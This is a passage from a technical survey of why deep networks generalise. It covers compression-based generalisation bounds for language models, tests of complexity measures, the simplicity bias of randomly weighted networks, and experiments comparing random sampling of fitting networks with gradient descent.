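A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss on each token is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. The loss has no upper limit, but Hoeffding's inequality applies only to bounded losses. The usual fix is to mix a little uniform guessing into the predictions, which keeps every token's probability above a fixed minimum.

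The bound also assumes independent examples, but tokens in a text depend on one another. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) therefore counted each document as one example. This left so few examples that they had to restrict training to a small set of directions in weight space. The resulting 124-million-weight model had a bound of 12.12 bits but often wrote ungrammatical text. An ordinarily trained model of the same size did far better on held-out text (4.35 bits against 10.53), but its bound was a vacuous 70.76 bits.

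In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count individual tokens as data points. They compared the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. Over a long text, these differences average close to zero even though the tokens are dependent. One of their datasets had 1.2 trillion tokens, which allowed much larger model files, so they could compress already trained models just by rounding the weights to a few levels (quantisation).

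| Model | Weights | Unit counted | Bound (bits per token) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, restricted training | 124 million | documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, restricted training | 849 million | documents | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, quantised | 124 million | tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, quantised | 774 million | tokens | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 2 bits per weight | 7 billion | tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
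| LLaMA2, 2 bits per weight | 70 billion | tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The token-level guarantee covers only fresh next tokens after passages already in the dataset, not new passages. It still certifies more than word-pair statistics, because the best bound for a model that simply tabulates which token follows which was 10.5 bits. Another weakness, visible in the last two rows, is that the 70-billion-weight model has the worse bound only because its file is larger.

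In practice, developers train larger models on more data. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget. Because their bound accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token, its main term grows in proportion to the file size per token instead of the square root of that size. In a typical case, with 3 bits per weight, the gap between training and true loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss in that case is about 2 nats, and guessing would give a loss of 11.

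Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models at 4 bits per weight, and it improved as the models grew. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it did not quantise properly. But at a fixed number of bits per weight the main term stays constant, so the improvement in the gap came from smaller terms. They also argued that the information stored per weight falls as models grow, but their estimate did not correspond to a usable code.

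Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, supplied such a code. It describes how to train the model instead of listing the weights:

1. A student model generates numbered candidate batches of text, using a random seed that the decoder shares.
2. A teacher model, itself training on real data, picks one of them in such a way that the chosen batch is distributed like the teacher's own output.
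3. The file records only the number of the chosen batch, and the student trains on that batch.

Anyone with the file and the seed can repeat the student's training without the teacher. Each step adds about KL(teacher‖student) bits to the file, which is small when the two models nearly agree, and the number of weights does not enter the calculation. For models trained at 20 tokens per weight, the file took about one bit per weight, and fewer for larger models. The resulting bounds were tighter than those from a hypothetical 4-bit quantisation that loses no accuracy. For a 247-million-weight model predicting single characters, the certified gap fell to 0.26 nats, where guessing gives a loss of 4.6 nats. Larger models also needed shorter files to reach the same loss.

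Producing the coded file can take prohibitively long, so Qiu and colleagues calculated its length without writing it. Another limitation is that the length never decreases, even if the student later forgets what it learned.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training after pre-training. It treats the pre-trained model as given, so only the bits needed to describe the change in the weights count toward its bounds.

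### What a certificate leaves unexplained

A short file and a low training error together guarantee a low true error. But the bound holds for any method of choosing h, so it doesn't explain why SGD arrived at a function with a short file when so many others fit the data. Finzi and colleagues accept this limit. They infer low complexity from the shape of the training curve, and why the curve has that shape remains open. Dziugaite and Roy worked from the hypothesis that SGD finds good solutions only if they are surrounded by a large volume of nearly equally good ones, but their bounds hold whether or not that hypothesis is true.

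The other difficulty is that the guarantee often applies to a substitute for the network of interest. Dziugaite and Roy bound the error of a randomised network, the LLaMA2 figures apply to rounded copies, and Qiu and colleagues certify the student rather than a model trained in the ordinary way. This is a minor problem when the substitute performs almost as well, but a serious one for the 2023 language-model bounds, where the certified model was much worse than the one whose success needed explaining.

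### Do complexity measures track generalisation?

Even a loose bound could be informative if it rose and fell with the true gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures, some taken from bounds and others from experiments, on over 10,000 convolutional networks trained with systematic changes to common training settings. Some measures looked promising, and others surprisingly failed. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), many of the measures that appear in bounds were negatively correlated with generalisation, so the networks they rated as simpler tended to do worse.

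An average over thousands of networks can hide settings in which a measure fails. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite and colleagues therefore tested whether each measure moves in the same direction as generalisation across the whole range of settings, including the least favourable. By that standard, no measure did better than chance. The results were more informative when only one setting changed at a time. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and those based on the norms of the weights did best when the learning rate changed. No measure reliably predicted the effects of width and depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures were right in a large share of cases.

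This test is demanding, because one bad setting is enough to fail it. But a theory of why networks generalise should still hold when their width changes.

### Can any measure be tight for every task?

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) argues that part of this failure is unavoidable. For example, suppose a learner in the three-digit problem has seen five labels and returns f₁. The error of f₁ is 0 if f₁ is the true function, but 3/8 if f₈ is, because f₁ is then wrong on all three unseen inputs. A measure calculated only from f₁ and the five labels has the same value in both cases, so it must be off by at least 3/16 in one of them.

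Their theorem extends this to any class of large VC dimension d when there are at most d/2 training examples. Any estimate based only on the training set and the learned function is then off by about 1/8 or more for a sizeable share of combinations of task and algorithm.

Letting the measure depend on the algorithm that produced the function helps only partly. If an algorithm does well on a favoured set of tasks, but other tasks can produce the same training data, it returns a favoured function either way, and the data can't show whether that function is right. Gastpar and colleagues calculate the effect for linear functions in arithmetic modulo a prime q, where two different functions agree on only 1/q of all inputs. With q = 11, the learned function's error is either 0 or 10/11. Every estimate of that error, even one that uses a full description of the algorithm, is off by at least 0.45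 with probability above 0.4.

Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge two possible replies to their theorems. The first is that their definition of an overparameterised setting, one where no algorithm can learn all the tasks under consideration from the available examples, may not describe the problems people care about. The second is that a bound need not be tight for every task, since anyone can check how tight it is for a particular trained network. The theorems do not rule out a tight bound for a given network on given data.

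They recommend stating the tasks or algorithms for which a bound is meant to be tight. A file-size bound is meant to be tight on tasks where some function with a short file fits the data.

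## How architecture and random weights favour simple functions

The error bounds don't explain why training finds functions with short files. Part of the reason is that, in many common architectures, networks with random weights mostly compute simple functions before any training.

The parameter-function map takes a setting of the weights to the function the network computes. The map is many-to-one. For example, swapping two hidden units together with all their weights leaves the function unchanged. Drawing the weights at random gives a distribution over functions, where P(f) is the probability that the network computes the function f. This distribution acts as an implicit prior. If the weights are drawn uniformly, P(f) is the fraction of the parameter space that maps to f.

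### Unused weights

Suppose N bits specify all of a network's weights, and the network computes f whenever k of those bits have particular values, whatever the other N − k are. Then at least 2^(N−k) of the 2^N possible settings produce f, a share of at least 2^(−k). This bound doesn't depend on N, so adding weights doesn't lower it if the network still computes f whatever values the added weights have.

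A network with four weights shows the effect. It has two binary inputs and one hidden ReLU unit, h = max(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, 0), and it outputs 1 if vh is positive and 0 otherwise. If each weight is +1 or −1, there are 16 settings:

| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| always 0 | 11 |
| always 1 | 1 |
| both inputs are 1 | 1 |
| neither input is 1 | 1 |
| x₁ is 1 or x₂ is 0 | 1 |
| x₂ is 1 or x₁ is 0 | 1 |

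If v = −1, the output is 0 whatever the other three weights are, so at least half of all settings compute "always 0". The function "both inputs are 1" needs specific values for all four weights, so its share is 1/16. But "always 1" also has a share of 1/16, although it is as easy to describe as "always 0". By this argument, functions that leave many weights free in a given architecture have larger shares, but they are not necessarily the functions people would call simple.

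Larger networks have unused weights for similar reasons. If a ReLU unit receives a negative sum on every input, it always outputs zero, and its outgoing weights can take any value.

### An upper limit on the share of complex functions

A counting argument gives an upper bound on the share P(f). At most 1/P(f) functions can be at least as probable as f. A program could go through every weight setting, rank the functions by probability and print the one at a given rank. Printing f takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for the rank, plus a fixed number of bits c to describe the architecture and the distribution of the weights. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is therefore at most about log₂(1/P(f)) + c, so P(f) is at most about 2^(−K(f)+c).

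Since nobody can compute K(f), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, used a practical version that Dingle and colleagues had developed for input-output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

Here K(f) is a computable estimate of the complexity of f, and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. The bound requires, among other things, that the map is much simpler than a typical function it produces.

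Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not prove that a network is biased. A network that computed every function with equal probability would also satisfy it. The bound also does not guarantee that any particular simple function is common, and it does not cover training. Experiments are needed to settle these questions.

### Counting functions of seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured P(f) for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for each combination. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions, and the network can express almost all of them.

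In one experiment, researchers sampled up to 10¹⁰ random settings of a network's weights and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared repeatedly, though even one repeat would be extremely improbable if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, with the r-th most common function having a probability of about 1.1%/r. If the law holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but the sample could confirm it only for the most common functions. Gaussian and uniform weights of various sizes gave nearly the same curve of frequency against rank.

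To measure complexity, they used a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which builds a dictionary of the patterns in the 128-bit string, so a repetitive string needs few entries. Every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. A drawback of this measure is that it depends on the order of the 128 inputs, which has nothing to do with the function. However, probability also correlated with other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function.

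Valle Pérez and colleagues also combined the prior over functions, P, with a PAC-Bayes bound. If Q is P restricted to the functions that fit the training data, the divergence KL(Q‖P) equals log(1/P(U)), where P(U) is the probability that random weights label the whole training set correctly. They estimated P(U) using a Gaussian process, which matches the random network when its layers are infinitely wide. For convolutional networks trained on 10,000 images in two classes, the bound on the error was 13.4% for MNIST digits, compared with an actual error of 2.3%, and 48.5% for CIFAR-10, compared with 32.0%.

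Working backwards from the MNIST bound gives a probability P(U) of roughly 2^(−2,000) that random weights fit the true labels. This is tiny, but the average for a set of 10,000 random binary labels is 2^(−10,000), so the prior strongly favours the true labels over typical random ones.

These bounds have two weaknesses. They depend on the assumed size of the random weights, and they rose above 50% when Valle Pérez and colleagues used the variance of weights measured after training. They also assume that SGD finds functions that fit the training data roughly in proportion to their share of parameter space, an assumption the next section examines.

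### Weakening the bias on purpose

The bias of a ReLU network hardly changes with the size of its random weights, so these experiments could not show that the bias makes the network generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, avoided this problem by using tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. In a tanh network with large random weights, small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer until the outputs are almost unrelated. In this chaotic regime, the bias towards simple functions is weaker.

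Their main network had seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh units. They drew its weights from Gaussians whose width σ ranged from 1 to 8, and again used Lempel-Ziv complexity. They estimated that even with σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias was still too weak to produce good generalisation on simple targets.

The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each one has a probability of about 2^(−aK), their total probability is about 2^((1−a)K). With a = 1, the growth in the number of functions cancels the fall in each one's probability, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. With a = 0.8, an extra 100 bits of complexity multiply the total by 2²⁰, about a million, so nearly all random networks compute complex functions. Mingard and colleagues found an almost flat distribution over complexity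 at σ = 1 and one heavily tilted towards complex functions at σ = 8. In his thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), Mingard describes the two regimes as a = 1 and a < 1.

They then trained both networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64, repeating this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. The optimiser was a variant of SGD that trains more often on the examples the network currently gets wrong.

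| | σ = 1 | σ = 8 | Uniform choice among fitting functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of random functions over complexity | almost flat | mostly complex | almost all complex |
| Error on simple targets | low | much higher | chance |
| Error on very complex targets | high | high | chance |

The σ = 1 network usually found functions simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 network usually found more complex ones.

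In a further experiment, they discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit enlarged the hypothesis space and steadily increased the error of the uniform learner, which has no bias towards simple functions. For the σ = 1 network, which has a strong bias towards them, raising the limit beyond the complexity of the target made little difference.

Larger starting weights also change the course of training, so a difference in test error cannot by itself show that the prior was responsible. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted the results without training the network:

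1. A function with error rate ε fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For each level of complexity, average this over the five functions closest to the target.
2. Multiply by the probability that random weights compute a function of that complexity.
3. Rescale so that the results sum to one.

The predictions matched the main trends in the complexity of the trained networks' functions, for both values of σ and several targets and training-set sizes. This is the best evidence that the prior itself matters, because the predictions use only the target (step 1) and untrained networks (step 2).

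The method needs a system small enough to enumerate functions near the target. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mingard and colleagues could only check the direction of the effect, and test error did rise with σ and with depth, as the account predicts. They claim to explain only why large networks generalise at all, not why one good network beats another, and they expect feature learning to be important for the second question.

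### The preferred complexity depends on the components

Tanh networks show that a bias towards simple functions is not automatic. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that produce this bias. They gave networks random weights and evaluated each one on a regular grid of inputs. They then measured the complexity of the output by its average frequency in a Fourier decomposition (high if the output fluctuates rapidly across the grid), its average order in a polynomial decomposition, and the size of its Lempel-Ziv dictionary. The three measures agreed closely.

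ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, the functions became much more complex as depth and weight size increased. The difference comes from how each activation responds to scaling. Multiplying a ReLU unit's weights and constant by 5 multiplies its output by 5 without changing its shape, but the same scaling turns a tanh unit's gentle slope into nearly a step.

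Other parts of the architecture also shifted the preference. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low with every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Gating, where one set of units multiplies another, raised complexity. Layer width had no effect, even though a wider network can represent more functions.

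Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. It adds up fixed sine waves with adjustable strengths, and with random weights its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it proved practically useless.

To test whether the preference survives training, the researchers used a two-class task based on the remainder when a sum of integers is divided by M. A smaller M makes the correct label alternate faster. A ReLU network generalised with M = 10 but not with M = 7 or M = 4, though it could fit those training sets perfectly. Some networks with other activations generalised in all three cases once the researchers tuned a constant that multiplies the input to each activation. The best constant was larger for the faster-alternating tasks. Some activations failed whatever the constant, so matching the network's preferred complexity to the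 target's helps but is not enough.

Teney and colleagues tested whether a trained network stays close to the function it starts with. They began gradient descent at weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture biased towards simple ones, and training still did not lead to a complex solution. The architecture therefore affects the result in ways that the complexity of the starting function does not capture.

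They also gave GPT-2, a transformer language model, random weights and prompted it with one random token. It produced fairly repetitive sequences of 100 tokens. ReLU activations made these simpler and tanh made them more complex, much as in the smaller networks.

### Convolution as a built-in restriction

A convolutional architecture makes some functions more common and rules others out. A layer that connects every pixel of a 28 × 28 image to every position of a 28 × 28 output has 784², or 614,656, weights, while a convolutional layer with one 3 × 3 filter has nine. The larger layer can compute the same function as the smaller one if most of its weights are zero and the rest repeat the same nine values, but random weights would essentially never form that pattern.

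A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. If we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way, we can shuffle the first-layer weights to match and get the same outputs. Random weights drawn independently from the same distribution are equally likely in either order, so the prior is the same for real photographs and consistently scrambled ones. A small filter breaks this symmetry because it combines only nearby pixels.

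The benefit depends on the task. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared a four-layer convolutional network with a fully connected network that had one hidden layer, each trained on 10,000 images in two classes. The convolutional network had lower error on MNIST (2.3% against 3.1%) and CIFAR-10 (32.0% against 34.1%), but they were almost equal on images of clothing (7.1% against 7.0%). These gaps are small, and the networks also differed in depth. Zhang and colleagues' kernel experiment gives stronger evidence, because random convolutional filters greatly reduced the error on CIFAR-10.

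### Transformers and sensitive functions

For transformers, researchers often measure simplicity by sensitivity, which is the number of input digits that would change the output if flipped individually. A constant function has an average sensitivity of 0 over all inputs. In the three-digit problem, the odd-number rule f₂ has the highest possible average, 3, because flipping any digit changes the answer. The average is 2.25 for f₁ and 1.5 for f₈, which has the lowest average of the eight functions that fit the data. A bias toward low sensitivity and a bias toward short programs are therefore different hypotheses about what networks learn, since the first would favour f₈ and the second might well favour f₂.

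Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and Their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that random transformers tend to compute functions of low sensitivity, and that trained ones learn such functions first. Hahn and Rofin (2024) gave a theoretical reason in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They proved that when a transformer's output is sensitive to many parts of a long input, its weights are at an isolated point in parameter space, where small changes to the weights stop it from computing the function. Highly sensitive functions therefore occupy little volume, like the functions that need every weight in the four-weight network.

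Parity functions are a natural test of the preference for low sensitivity, because changing any digit they use changes the output. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared a small transformer with a fully connected network on strings of d binary digits. The label was 1 if the number of 1s in half of the positions was odd, and the networks were not told which half. For d = 16, both learned the rule from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the possible strings, so the preference did not prevent them from learning a highly sensitive function.

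When Paren made some of the labels wrong, the transformer's accuracy dropped less than that of the fully connected network, which often memorised the errors. But the transformer did worse on longer strings. This fits a stronger preference for simple functions, though the comparison was very uneven. The transformer had about 35 times as many weights, and only it was trained with dropout and weight decay, which both discourage memorisation.

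More data sometimes made the transformer worse. With d = 18 and 10,000 training steps, it reached these accuracies:

| Training examples | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |

With 2,400 examples it memorised the data, and with 80,000 it learned nothing in the time available. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer trained on 80,000 examples reached 100% on both measures. The failure in the last row was therefore due to slow optimisation, and it would be a mistake to read it as a preference among functions that fit. (How networks come to learn parities over time is a subject for a later section.)

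### Is this Occam's razor?

The prior from random weights resembles the one in a universal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. In its modern form, the method feeds random bits to a general-purpose computer and weights each output by its probability. A program of L bits turns up with probability 2^(−L), so outputs with short programs get more weight. The resulting predictor eventually gets every computable sequence right, but no algorithm can carry it out. Mingard and colleagues note a qualitative similarity to neural networks and suggest exploring it.

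Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that this would add much. The guarantee for Solomonoff's predictor depends on giving some weight to every computable possibility, and no predictor we can actually run has that guarantee. Calling a method an approximation to Solomonoff's also excludes very little, because for any computable prediction method, however bad, we can choose a general-purpose computer and a time limit that make it count as one. Sterkenburg still considers the measured bias interesting and possibly significant, but as a starting point for asking which kinds of data it suits.

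The criticism does little to weaken the experimental results. Mingard and colleagues' prediction uses a distribution measured with a particular compressor and doesn't depend on Solomonoff's theory. Valle Pérez and colleagues' results hold for several measures of complexity, so they don't depend on one arbitrary choice of language. But the criticism is a reason not to treat the agreement between those measures as evidence of a single, universal simplicity. For example, parity has a very short program but maximal sensitivity, and "always 1", though simple, was rare in the four-weight network.

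The broader objection from Sterkenburg and colleagues, that a preference for simple functions helps only if it suits the task, also applies here. Mingard and colleagues accept this condition. Their account relies on structured data as well as the prior, and their own networks failed on complex targets. We still need to explain why real tasks meet the condition.

One answer is that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too sweeping and point out that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but the world's simplicity cannot then explain that success. Another answer is that people collect and organise data in ways that make simple patterns available. Goldblum and colleagues found that real labels compress well, which supports the premise that the data are simple but does not show which answer is correct. A more modest approach is to look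 for the relevant structure in one domain at a time. For example, Batterman and Woodward argued in 2025 that natural images have characteristic statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit.

Teney and colleagues suggest that popular architectures match real data because researchers tried many and kept the ones that worked, including those with ReLUs and residual connections. This implies that the match may fail on tasks that played little part in that search for architectures. In follow-up work from 2025, they found that ReLU networks were close to optimal for classifying images but not for learning from tables of data.

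## Random sampling of fitting networks compared with gradient descent

Networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, but gradient descent might reach functions that random draws would almost never produce. To test how much gradient descent matters, we can draw all the weights at random, check whether the network fits the training data, and repeat until one does. The volume hypothesis is that these networks generalise about as well as those trained by SGD, because most of the parameter space that fits the data also generalises. If this is right, the choice of optimiser has little effect on generalisation.

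### Guess-and-check

Researchers call this procedure guess-and-check. It returns each fitting function with probability proportional to its share of parameter space, so it samples exactly from the posterior under the random-weight prior.

For example, suppose we train the four-weight network from the previous section on the three inputs that contain a zero, all labelled 0. Of the 16 weight settings, 12 fit these labels. Eleven of them compute "always 0" and one computes "both inputs are 1", so guess-and-check returns "always 0" 11 times out of 12.

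How many examples the procedure needs depends on p, the probability that a single draw computes the target function exactly:

1. Imagine listing the random draws before looking at the data. The target turns up after about 1/p draws.
2. The target fits every correctly labelled training set, so guess-and-check stops there at the latest. It is therefore choosing among about 1/p hypotheses, however many the network can represent.
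3. A hypothesis with a true error above ε fits n independent examples with probability below e^(−εn). The chance that any of the 1/p hypotheses does so is at most about e^(−εn)/p, which is small once n is somewhat larger than log(1/p)/ε.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that (log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ))/ε examples are enough for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is 2^(−1,000), about 7,000 examples are enough for an error below 10% with probability at least 95%.

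Random sampling is much harder to run than to analyse. If random networks matched labels no more often than coin tosses, fitting 32 two-class labels would take about 4.3 billion draws on average, and each further example would double that number. Experiments therefore have to be tiny or use an approximation.

### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, approximated random sampling with a Gaussian process, which describes the same network with infinitely wide layers. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even digits, stopping once it fitted all 10,000 MNIST training images. They repeated this a million times from different starting weights and drew a million functions from the Gaussian process. They counted two functions as the same if their labels matched on 100 test images,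 which still leaves about 10³⁰ possible functions.

The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Both methods put 90% of their probability on the same few tens of functions, and the probabilities they gave each of these functions usually differed by no more than a factor of ten. Results were similar for Adam and other variants of SGD, for convolutional networks, and for a network that classified film reviews.

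This agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were roughly independent. The probability of a whole function is then close to a product of 100 probabilities, one per image, so the two methods mainly agree about which few images are difficult.

Mingard and colleagues explain the match by how much of parameter space each function occupies. If one function occupies vastly more than another, more starting points probably lead to it. The match should then weaken when the volumes are less uneven, and it did when 20% of the training labels were randomised. The error was 13.4% for the optimiser and 5.80% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability, but only 24.3% of the optimiser's.

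### Experiments with up to 32 examples

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran guess-and-check itself and proposed the volume hypothesis. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, and 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. LeNet can fit these training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images, yet the networks found by guess-and-check had test accuracy comparable to those trained with SGD.

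That result depends on how the networks are compared. Once a ReLU network fits its data, scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing any predicted class. Chiang and colleagues therefore normalised the weights and compared only networks with similar losses. In slides about the work, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most networks found by guess-and-check have higher losses. This weakens the evidence considerably, since the volume hypothesis is about typical fitting networks.

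Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights were also a problem. Chiang and colleagues had drawn them uniformly from −1 to 1, which made them unusually large. The network's outputs are then so large that the loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as the labels are right, and SGD stops with some training images close to the decision boundary. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. When Peleg and Hein scaled the starting weights to the size of each layer, as is standard, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess-and-check's accuracy stayed the same, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant does not change this network's predicted classes.

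They also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check, which already fitted every training image. Further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. The better solutions must therefore occupy a small part of the fitting region, and SGD moves towards them.

Wider networks generalised better when trained by SGD, but not when drawn at random from those that fit the training data, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Adding layers made randomly drawn networks generalise worse, and made SGD-trained networks generalise worse or no differently. They attribute this effect of depth to the architecture, but do not claim that depth is harmful in general. Their experiments used at most 32 examples, so they could not show what happens when data are plentiful.

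### Measuring volumes with the Wang-Landau method

Yang and colleagues (2026) used many more training examples and reached the opposite conclusion. In many of their models, the typical fitting network generalised about as well as one trained by SGD, or better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that training set size explained the disagreement, and studied training sets of 30 to 600 examples.

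They gave every weight a value of +1 or −1, so that measuring volume means counting settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Their base network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 settings, far too many to count directly. The Wang-Landau method, which comes from statistical physics, estimates the relative sizes of g with a random walk:

1. Set g = 1 for every pair (A, Q), and set an adjustment factor f to e, about 2.718.
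2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new accuracies, (A′, Q′).
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Multiply g for the current pair by f, and add one to that pair's visit count.
5. When every pair has had a similar number of visits, reset the counts, replace f with its square root and continue. Stop when f is very close to 1.

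Suppose one pair contains 1,000 times as many settings as another. An ordinary random walk would visit the larger pair about 1,000 times as often. In this method, each visit to a pair raises its g, which makes later moves into it less likely. The walk visits both pairs equally often only when the larger pair's g is about 1,000 times the other's.

Among the settings that fit every training example, Pakman and colleagues looked for the test accuracy with the largest g. The volume falls away so fast on either side of this peak that a randomly drawn fitting network would almost certainly be close to it. They compared the peak with networks trained by a form of gradient descent adapted to binary weights, using either the whole training set for each step (full-batch) or small batches (SGD). The results for the base network on MNIST, with all ten digits, were:

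| Training examples | Random fitting | Full-batch gradient descent | Lead | SGD | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points | 55.9% | 27.4 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points | 81.7% | 6.7 points |

They ran 12 such comparisons, covering three networks, two datasets and both forms of gradient descent. The lead shrank in all 12 between 30 and 300 examples, but between 300 and 600 it grew in four, three of which used the deeper network.

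Whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more data also depends on the unit of measurement. In the table, random fitting made 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Against SGD the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4, but SGD also fell further behind full-batch gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the optimiser matters less and the architecture more as data accumulate. The shrinking lead in percentage points supports this, but the error ratios make it less clear that the optimiser's advantage would disappear.

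The result comes from small networks with binary weights, which limits how far it extends. Even for these networks, a single estimate took up to 645 hours. Pakman and colleagues say they did not aim to model modern large-scale training.

### Why typical fitting networks can generalise

The formula log(1/p)/ε is useful only if p is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues bounded p by assuming that a narrow "teacher" network generates the labels and that guess-and-check draws a wider "student". Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

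Suppose the teacher and student each have d inputs, one hidden layer and no bias terms, with k hidden units in the teacher and K in the student. The student computes the teacher's function if k of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the outgoing weights of the others are zero. This fixes dk incoming weights and K outgoing ones, and leaves the other incoming weights free. So p is at least Q^(−(dk + K)).

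With 100 inputs, 5 teacher units, 1,000 student units and 16 possible values per weight, only 1,500 of the student's 101,000 weights need particular values to match the teacher. About 42,000 examples then guarantee an error below 10%, whereas a bound that counts all the student's weights requires 2.8 million. In deeper networks, widening the student increases the number of examples needed by more, unless each unit has its own scaling factor that can switch it off.

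The share of fitting networks with an error above ε also shrinks exponentially with more training examples. An optimiser can therefore generalise badly only if it tends to find a very rare kind of solution. These results depend on a narrow teacher that is exactly right. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would be consistent with the ImageNet error of ResNet50, a standard image network, if there were a teacher with about 159,000 weights, but they cannot check whether one exists.

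Most of their results also require weights restricted to a fixed set of values. With continuous weights, exact copies of the teacher have zero volume. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang solved this for deep ReLU networks by letting each copied weight vary slightly and limiting how much this can change the output. They assume that a network of width w and depth d closely approximates the target, and that guess-and-check draws continuous, bounded weights for a network of width W and depth D. The error rate is then at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs. For w = 5, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 150,000, while the large network has about ten million weights.

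Their theorem also covers wrong labels. The proof adds a narrow spike to the small network's function at each mislabeled example, so a fairly small network still fits all the labels. If a fraction q of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error rate approaches roughly Wq. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

### When extra width ruins random fitting

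Both bounds get worse as the student gets wider. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that in some cases, randomly sampled networks that fit the training data also generalise worse as they get wider. They studied matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover a matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. The model is a product of weight matrices, like a network with no nonlinearity, although they also allow a nonlinearity between the layers.

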